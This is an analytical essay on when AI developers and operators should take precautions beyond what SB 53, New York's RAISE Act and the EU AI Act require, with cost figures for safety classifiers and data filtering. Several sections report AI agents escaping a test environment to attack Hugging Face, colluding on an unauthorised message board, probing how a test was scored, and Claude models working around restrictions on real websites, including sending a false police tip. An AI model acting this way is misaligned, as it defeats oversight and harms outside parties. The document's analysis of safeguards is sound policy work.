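If no law addresses a risk, a firm can legally take no precautions against it. The firm should then look especially hard for worthwhile precautions, because the first dollars spent on reducing a risk usually prevent the most harm, as in Shavell's three-level example.

A firm that finds a gap in the law should try to find out why it exists, because a gap alone does not prove that a precaution is worthwhile. Lawmakers may have left a risk out because it is small or because another law already deals with it. But they may also have wanted to spare small companies, failed to anticipate the risk or given in to lobbying, and none of these last three reasons implies that the risk is small.

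In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The law contains no general duty to take that much care, so the legislators were relying on developers to take it voluntarily or on other laws to require it.

### Developers and harms below the thresholds

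Computing power is a convenient way to decide which developers to regulate, because a company can usually estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor measure of danger. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and deployed it in the EU would fall under the EU's rules but not California's or New York's. A start-up that adapts another company's large model is probably outside the two state laws too, because they define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself used. As training methods improve, developers will also need less computing power to reach a given level of ability.

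Newsom made a related criticism when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" (KQED). SB 53 nevertheless uses a computing threshold. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. A state agency must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. Until they change, a developer just below a threshold should judge its model's risk by what the model can do, because the exemption only determines which legal requirements apply.

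The definition of catastrophe excludes many large harms. An incident that injured 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not qualify. Nor would a thousand separate incidents that each did $2 million of damage, although together they would cost $2 billion. Excluded harms can also have a higher expected cost than those the definition covers. A 1% chance of $1.1 billion in damage is an expected harm of $11 million, while a product that is certain to cause $50 million of scattered losses has more than four times as much. A firm that assessed only catastrophic risks could therefore miss most of the harm it does, although the law may be right to concentrate on disasters, which can be irreversible and which a company may be unable to pay for.

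Whether a developer must report the theft of a model depends on how the rules define a reportable incident. In California, a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. If the theft had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would have no duty to report it on that ground. Under the EU Code, the same theft would be a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days. A company covered only by the American laws could voluntarily adopt the EU deadline, which would take little effort and give the authorities time to act before anyone used the stolen model.

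### Risks missing from the lists

The EU Code's list of risks includes harmful manipulation, such as a model influencing many people's beliefs or behaviour, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not list it. The EU Code also lists cyber offence in general, while the American laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang closely directed a model in a cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage, the American laws would arguably not cover it, even though the harm to the victims would be the same.

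California and New York also exclude risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. This is reasonable when a model merely repeats a textbook, but harder to justify when it gathers scattered facts and explains them to someone who could not have found or understood them alone. A developer could argue about whether the result in that case was "substantially similar". A cautious developer would test how much its model helps people and would not rely on the exclusion.

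These lists leave out other harms, including bad medical advice, discrimination and ordinary software failures. Some of these harms fall under older laws on medicine, employment or consumer protection, so a firm has to check those laws before recording a gap. SB 53's duties apply in addition to a developer's other legal obligations.

### Operators and the postponed EU duties

The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on developers. A hospital that buys a model to sort referrals does not have to write a framework under either law, and the developer's framework may not mention hospitals.

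The EU intended to regulate operators more directly. Its AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, but a 2026 amendment postponed them. 高 reports that the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. A hospital whose referral tool falls into one of these groups therefore has a year or more before these duties bind it.

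A postponed duty is a stronger reason for voluntary precaution than most gaps in the law, because lawmakers have already decided that such uses need safeguards and have changed only the date. A hospital that has staff start checking the tool's decisions now will prevent some harm before the deadline, and it will have to spend the money eventually. Starting early therefore adds only the cost of running the checks until the deadline, plus the risk that lawmakers change the rules again and make part of the work useless.

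Since 2 August 2026, operators in the EU have had to label deepfakes and tell people when a system is analysing their emotions. For example, a shop whose cameras read customers' emotions from their faces to choose advertisements must put up a clear notice. The notice does not make the system's judgements more accurate.

National enforcement may be slow as well, so an operator that relies on inspectors to point out problems may wait a long time. By March 2026, only eight EU member states had told the Commission about the single contact points for their regulators, which were due in August 2025.

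### What happens before release

Developers often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, sometimes without the safeguards customers would get. Two cases in 2026 showed that the reporting laws barely cover this period.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August 2026. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 AI agents running on the models had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said the agents were looking for the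 answers to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

OpenAI disclosed the incident, but state law arguably did not require it to. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that most of the definition applies only after serious harm has happened. Without such harm, a developer has to report only if a model used deception to subvert its developer's controls, did so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and thereby showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

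Arnold and Llerena think the break-in may have met some of these conditions but probably not all. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, though it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking, although KQED describes the law as expressly excluding that kind of evaluation. The hardest condition to meet is the increased risk of catastrophe, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A California emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, since it applies to the same narrow set of incidents.

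The definition is also hard to apply because a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has increased, even though a reporting law is meant to uncover that kind of information. Developers can avoid this problem by voluntarily reporting near misses before they know how to classify them.

The second case involved less damage but a wider range of websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) described how one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site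 marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifically requires this precaution, and it probably makes the evaluations less realistic.

Some existing legal duties did cover these events. SB 53 requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and to follow those frameworks. It also forbids them to mislead the public about how they manage catastrophic risk. More general laws also apply, and California later sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that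 OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, regulators could have learned from many incidents besides the break-in.

In Europe, the Code's requirement to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days seems to fit the Hugging Face incident better than California's definition does. But the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

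SB 53's duty to send California summaries of internal risk assessments covers "any assessment" a developer makes, but the law sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly the developer must assess its models. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of requirement gives companies an incentive to assess less. A developer that wants to do more than the law requires could commit to assessing every powerful model before using it widely inside the company. The law may eventually require more, since OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

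### Recording the gaps

A firm can record the gaps it finds in the law in a table like this one, replacing the examples with its own products and adding the sector laws that apply to them. The reasons for the gaps are partly guesses, but they help the firm decide which risks to examine first.

| Risk or activity | Existing duty | Likely reason for the gap | Precaution to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
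| Unreleased model attacks an outside website during testing | Follow own framework; report only if the incident meets a narrow definition | Lawmakers focused on released models and serious harm | Stronger isolation, live monitoring, reporting of near misses |
| Thieves copy model weights but nobody is hurt | EU Code signatories report within 5 days; no critical-incident report in California | California's definition requires injury | Report everywhere by the EU deadline |
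| Capable model trained with less than 10^25 operations | None under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's rules for the most capable models | Lawmakers wanted to spare smaller developers | Test for dangerous abilities before release |
| Criminals direct a model in a large cyberattack | EU Code signatories assess the risk; American definitions arguably exclude it | American laws focus on unsupervised models | Monitor for misuse and suspend accounts |
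| Hospital tool sorts referrals wrongly | Medical and privacy laws; any EU high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Lawmakers postponed the duties | Have staff check decisions now |

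## Judging whether a firm's own risk is unusually high

SB 53 requires the same things of every large frontier developer, whether its newest model is bad at hacking or better at it than most professionals. A firm therefore has to judge for itself, often from poor evidence, whether it is riskier than the kind of firm lawmakers had in mind.

### Signs of unusually high risk

A developer can start with what its model can do. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. That gap matters more than the score because existing safeguards reflect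 experience with older models. However, the simulation was easier than many real attacks, since nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

The number and type of users matter too. If one user in a million would try to attack a hospital, a developer with 100,000 users probably has no such user, and a developer with 500 million has about 500. More people could also do harm with a model that takes less skill to operate. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes one person who found that Mythos could detect more flaws from a weaker prompt, whereas earlier models had needed detailed instructions.

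Giving a model more access can raise the risk even if the model has become more reliable. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic's staff found Mythos more reliable than earlier models, so they often gave it more access and checked on it less, which made its rare failures more worrying. If a model fails half as often but each failure does three times the damage, expected harm rises by half.

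Some harm is also harder to reverse. A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that people have downloaded, and switching off a model does not return stolen records.

A model that is well ahead of its competitors gives people abilities they cannot get elsewhere. Restricting a model prevents less harm if criminals can already buy the same help from a rival. The risk a model adds can therefore fall as competitors catch up, even if the model does not change.

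These factors multiply. If a developer has twice the typical number of users, each user is twice as likely to cause an accident, and each accident does 1.5 times the typical damage, then the expected harm is six times the typical level, although none of the three figures looks alarming alone.

### One model in two jobs

Operators can ask the same questions, but their answers depend mostly on what they let the system do. Suppose a bank uses one model both to answer customers' questions and to make payments, and it makes one mistake in every 1,000 tasks. This figure and the others here are invented.

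| | Answering questions | Making payments |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Mistakes per month | 100 | 10 |
| Average loss per mistake, after corrections | $5 | $2,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $500 | $20,000 |

The payment system does a tenth as many tasks but causes 40 times as much harm. The real difference would probably be larger, because a system that can move money attracts people who try to trick it. The bank could hold each payment for a day, which would make more mistakes reversible, or have an employee approve every payment above $1,000. Neither precaution would make sense for routine questions.

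An operator should therefore assess each use separately, and again whenever someone gives the system a new permission. The developer's test results are not enough, because the developer may not know what the bank has connected to the model.

### What developers know and regulators do not

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information that developers have and governments often lack, including current and planned training runs, how customers use a model, safety test results, signs of dangerous abilities, and near misses. A developer can also see which harmful requests its safeguards blocked, and which ones got through and were noticed only later.

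The most important information may concern models the public has never heard of. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos available to its staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. During that time, outsiders could know about its abilities only if Anthropic told them or let them test it.

Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The quarterly summary of internal risk that SB 53 normally requires may describe a model the company has already replaced.

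People can also learn more about a model that has not changed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The paper appeared 16 weeks after Anthropic announced how it would release the model.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Tests before release have also become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests.

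Firms face a milder version of this dilemma because they can drop a precaution much faster than a legislature can repeal a law. Acting on thin evidence is therefore more reasonable for a firm, as long as the precaution is temporary.

### Claude Opus 4: a danger that tests could not rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. Its evidence was thin, but it worried that the model might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

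Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of Anthropic's tests, a controlled trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The other six developers in the comparison listed no trial of this kind.

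According to *Primers • Claude 4*, the group without Claude scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was 2.8 times. But each score had a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the results were compatible with ratios from about 1.3 to 6. The trial tested only written plans, and someone with a good plan might still fail in the laboratory.

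Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives other reasons for concern. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model needed stronger protections, but it could not rule out that need.

Anthropic added software that checks requests and answers in real time and blocks a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also offered rewards for finding ways around this software. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made such large files harder to steal. Anthropic expected the new software to use a moderate amount of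 extra computing power and to block some legitimate questions.

No American law specifically required these protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the same month, noted that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's duties for developers applied yet. The law therefore required almost no care against this risk, so Opus 4 is an example of missing rules as well as unusually high risk.

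Anthropic's own policy required stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold, so an inconclusive test meant the protections were required. If the policy had required them only once a test exceeded the limit, a result of 2.53 would not have triggered them.

This seems the better rule when a precaution is a small burden and easy to reverse, but the possible harm is large and hard to reverse. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found them unnecessary. It could have waited a very long time for proof. In April 2026, it still found it hard to be confident whether Mythos, a much more capable model, had passed a similar threshold.

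### Claude Mythos Preview: a sudden jump in ability

With Mythos, Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

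Before letting staff widely use an early version of the model, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems, which it had never done before. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it would not make the model generally available. It offered access to large companies, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

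SB 53 was in force by then, but it did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. A general release in Europe without adequate safeguards against cyberattacks might have broken the EU's rules, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the company's own safety policy did not require the restriction either. Restricting Mythos was therefore an unusually clear example of voluntary precaution.

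At first, it was less clear whether the danger justified the extra precautions. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who suspected hype and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber appeared as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing attacks in outside tests.

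Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons showed little difference between the two models because they used a weaker, early version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

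Most of these benchmarks measure the ability to exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search for them. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, used Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

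On this evidence, Anthropic was right to treat Mythos as unusually dangerous, even if some of the fears were exaggerated. The estimate also suggests that tight restrictions might become less useful after about seven months, when competitors may have caught up. Withholding the model would then prevent less misuse while still depriving defenders of it. Anthropic widened access in stages. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October it opened its most capable models to security professionals who passed its checks.

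### When the government knows more

A firm may understand its model better than the government does and still know less about the harm the model could cause. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

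The companies understood the mathematics, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, presumably knew more about which secret systems relied on it and what foreign spies could do. This resembles Shavell's extended model, in which the regulator can see some of the harm that firms can't.

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) said the request was already weeks old, but neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the Trump administration had requested a pause, and that intelligence officials feared China might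 steal the work. It was unclear whether every company had complied. The NSA then disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If the agency did make the request, complying would have been a voluntary precaution. The company should also have raised its own estimate of the danger, because an agency that asks a company to stop, even without explaining why, probably thinks the danger is greater than the company does.

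How far to raise it depends on how much the company trusts the agency. The NSA makes and breaks codes, so it may have its own reasons to want few people to know about a weakness. Its public messages were also hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, but reported no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement with two other federal bodies.

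The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Instead of pausing, they restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They also planned to move their own systems to safer encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned. These steps reduce the risk of theft, but not as much as never producing the findings would have.

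### Why a firm may misjudge its own risk

A firm that judges its own risk may be too optimistic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI wrongly believed the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in were isolated, and that it later said it could have reacted sooner.

Commercial interests can also distort a firm's judgement. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors they were growing fast while assuring governments their models were safe. If passing a danger threshold triggers costly duties, a developer has a reason not to declare that its model has passed. But a developer may also exaggerate a danger, because a model that seems too powerful to release is good publicity.

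Even an honest firm can miss what its model can do. In the published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) discloses that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The Mythos system card describes mistakes found late in testing that could have led Anthropic to underestimate the model. Mythos also scored so well on many tests that they no longer measured its limits, so the company had to rely more on staff opinions.

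These are good reasons to distrust a firm that concludes it is safe, but weaker reasons for the firm to fall back on the legal minimum, because regulators depend heavily on information from the firm and usually get it after the firm does. A firm that doubts its own judgement can ask other people to check it.

### Outside tests and reports to government

Outside testing is itself a precaution, and it takes time and requires a firm to give up some secrecy. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos before Anthropic announced it, and Anthropic used their findings in its own assessment. Competitors can also test each other's models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their public models in the summer of 2025, looking for problems that their own tests might have missed.

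Voluntary reports to government can prevent harm outside the firm. A company that finds a weakness in widely used encryption can update its own systems but cannot make banks and government departments update theirs. After the two companies reported their findings, the government urged everyone to move to safer encryption. SB 53's narrow reporting duty would probably not have covered these findings.

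Kolt and colleagues propose a system for sharing this kind of information. Developers would tell governments about their models, risks, safeguards and plans for future training. They would share only the information about risks and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. Developers could read competitors' reports only if they contributed their own, which would give each company a reason to take part.

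Outside testers can still miss a danger if they have too little time or the wrong version of a model. One of Anthropic's outside partners had so little time to test Mythos's research abilities that its results were only a lower bound on what the model could do. Epoch AI's review shows how results from an early version can mislead people about the final one.

Reporting works only if the recipient can use the information and keep it safe. Kolt and colleagues argue that a government body needs secure systems, technical skill, the authority to act and independence, and that governments will need time to develop all four. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency able to test the best models thoroughly. But the NSA works largely in secret, so the public cannot easily check whether it asks for too much or too little. A detailed report about a weakness in encryption would be valuable to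 a thief, so each additional recipient adds some risk.

Outsiders may also lack the power to act on what they find. In April 2026, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, but neither power lets a reviewer stop a release.

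## Costing a precaution and deciding how much to take

A firm that has estimated its own risk knows roughly how much harm it could prevent, but not what preventing it would cost. Suppose a developer thinks its main product has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so no precaution against this accident is worth more than that.

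### What a precaution costs

Some precautions use computing power. For example, a developer that checks every answer its model gives must pay to run a second program on every request. Precautions also take staff time, because engineers have to build and maintain the safeguards, specialists decide what to block, and someone reads the alerts.

Delay can be the largest cost of a precaution. If a product would earn $1 million of profit a week, a six-week delay costs the firm up to $6 million, though less if some customers wait to buy it. If customers buy from a competitor instead, the firm loses the full amount, but society loses much less, unless the competitor is less careful. The firm therefore needs to estimate the cost of delay to itself and to society separately.

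When a safeguard refuses a legitimate request, most of the harm falls on the user. Users also lose out when a developer removes an ability from a model. For example, reducing a model's knowledge of viruses makes it less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to would-be attackers.

Developers have published good measurements of computing costs and refusals, but figures for staff time and delay are much harder to find. A firm that relied only on published figures would underestimate what precautions cost.

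### What developers have measured

Some of the most detailed figures come from filters that Anthropic built to stop people from using its models to make weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained extra language models to check users' requests and the main model's answers against written rules about permitted and forbidden topics. The filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of live requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

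The researchers also invited 405 people to test an early prototype by trying to defeat it, and offered up to $15,000 for success. They estimated that the testers spent about 4,720 hours on it. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $470,000 of skilled work, although Anthropic paid for results rather than time.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computing the filters need. They first replaced the separate checks with one that reads the request and answer together, which worked better but used 50% more computing. They then had a small model screen everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. Finally, they replaced the small model with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger check.

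| Design | Computing used by the filters (2025 design = 100) | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small model first, larger model if suspicious | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger model if suspicious | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The researchers tested the last design on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original. The table suggests that the new design accounts for only part of the fall in refusals, because the version of the older design in this comparison refused 0.073% of requests, not 0.38%. Anthropic had probably already tuned it better. The reduction in computing is much clearer, and testers also found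 serious weaknesses less often.

Suppose the developer with $10 million of expected harm spends $100 million a year running its model and receives a billion requests. The 2025 filters would have cost it $23.7 million in computing, more than twice the harm they could prevent, and refused 3.8 million more requests. The 2026 filters would cost about $1 million and refuse 500,000 requests. If each refusal cost a user 50 cents of time and annoyance, the refusals would add $250,000. A firm that rejected a precaution a year ago because it was too expensive should therefore price it again.

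A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in some versions they then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, or about a day and a half on 80 processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, that would cost less than $10,000.

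The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training, which matters for models that anyone can download and modify. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and the researchers tested the models mainly with multiple-choice questions. Expertise may cost more than computing. The team relied on existing biology documents and test questions from a set that cost more than $200,000 to make.

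Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried something similar in October 2026 on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyberattack material from two stages of training before making the model's weights public. To measure the effect, the company gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and three attempts to exploit each one (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

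The previous model had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026), so the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement. Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid having open weights "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). On Moonshot's own test, the removal lowered the model's score from above a rival open model's 85.7% to below it.

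It is less clear what Moonshot gave up. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That is a strong score, but only running the same test on the unfiltered version would show whether the removal reduced the model's coding ability. Defenders also lost some of the model's help, since people who check their own software for flaws need many of the same skills as attackers.

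### Why the same precaution is cheaper for some firms

A filter that reads a model's internal computations can need very little extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a filter, called a probe, would need about 377,000 operations for each token, or piece of a word, on a mid-sized open model, while even a small separate language model would need about 8 billion. A hospital that uses a model over the internet cannot see those internal computations, so it would have to pay for a separate filter or rely on the developer's.

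Large firms can spread fixed costs over more requests. The $470,000 of testing comes to 0.047 cents per request for a firm with a billion requests, but 47 cents for a firm with a million. Firms can also save money by reusing what others have published. For example, O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, so other developers don't have to write their own.

The cost of a precaution also depends on when a developer takes it. Filtering data is cheap before training begins, but a developer that has already trained its model may have to train it again. Moonshot was planning more training anyway, so it could leave out the cyberattack material without paying for an extra run.

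Refusals are a bigger problem for some firms' users than for others'. A company that sells a writing assistant to estate agents can block questions about viruses and hardly anyone will notice, but the same filter could ruin a product for biologists.

Together, these differences can be large. If lawmakers left out a precaution because it would cost a start-up $3 million, a large developer that could add it for $300,000 may still have good reason to do so.

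### Three measures and where to stop

Suppose the developer with the 2% risk can add three measures in order. Measure A might be an automatic filter, B a team that reviews the filter's alerts around the clock, and C an independent team that repeats every safety test.

| Measure | Added yearly cost | Chance of accident afterwards | Expected harm it prevents | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
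| None | – | 2% | – | $10 million |
| A | $1 million | 1% | $5 million | $6 million |
| B | $2 million | 0.5% | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |
| C | $3 million | 0.3% | $1 million | $7.5 million |

A and B each prevent more harm than they cost, and C does not, so the developer should stop after B. A developer that assessed all three only as a package could miss this, because together they cost $6 million and prevent $8.5 million of harm, with most of the benefit coming from A and B.

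Assessing each measure on its own can also overstate their combined benefit. Suppose the expected harm is $10 million, and measures A and B each halve whatever risk remains. Either one alone would prevent $5 million of harm, but the two together would prevent only $7.5 million, because the second measure has less risk left to reduce.

C would be worth taking at a more dangerous firm. If an accident would do $2.5 billion of harm, five times as much, C would prevent $5 million of harm a year for its $3 million cost. C would also be worth taking at a firm that could do it cheaply. If the developer already employed a second testing team for another product, it might be able to add C for $600,000 and prevent $1 million of harm.

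### What the firm would choose for its own sake

Suppose the law requires none of these measures, the developer has $200 million in assets, and victims have a 50% chance of suing successfully. If the developer is strictly liable, it expects an accident to cost it $100 million, only a fifth of the harm.

Precaution A reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point, which saves the firm $1 million in expected damages. It also costs $1 million, so the firm breaks even. Precaution B saves the firm $500,000 but costs $2 million.

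A firm that looked only at its own costs could therefore reject both measures, and society's total cost would be $10 million a year instead of $5.5 million. If the firm already had A, adding B would cost it a net $1.5 million a year and prevent $2.5 million of harm. It would add B out of self-interest only if B cost less than $500,000.

Managers should do both calculations and label them clearly. Someone who sees only the private calculation may sincerely believe that B is a waste of money.

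### Spending more than the harm prevented

So far, the developer has rejected any measure that costs more than the harm it prevents. British safety law is stricter. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the Court of Appeal interpreted in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the ruling. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them".

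UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the regulator's view, turns this into a formula. A firm can refuse a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > *DF*,

where *DF* is a "disproportion factor" of more than 1. HSE has no fixed factor, but its nuclear inspectors have started from 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. C costs three times as much as the harm it prevents. The developer could refuse it at a factor of 2 but would have to adopt it at 10. At 3, C is exactly on the line, and the formula would still require it.

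A firm also has to subtract what a precaution saves it from the precaution's cost, according to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. If C's extra testing saved the developer $1.2 million in repairs, the net cost would be $1.8 million and the testing would pass even at a factor of 2. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* adds that a firm should count every risk a measure reduces, including risks the firm was not trying to reduce.

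The test is still in use, and Britain's rail regulator reviewed its guidance on it in February 2025 (ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025)). But it is vague. UKOPA (2025), an association of pipeline operators, points out that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. A developer that adopts the test voluntarily should therefore choose its factor before it knows what the next measure costs, because otherwise it can always find one that excludes the measure.

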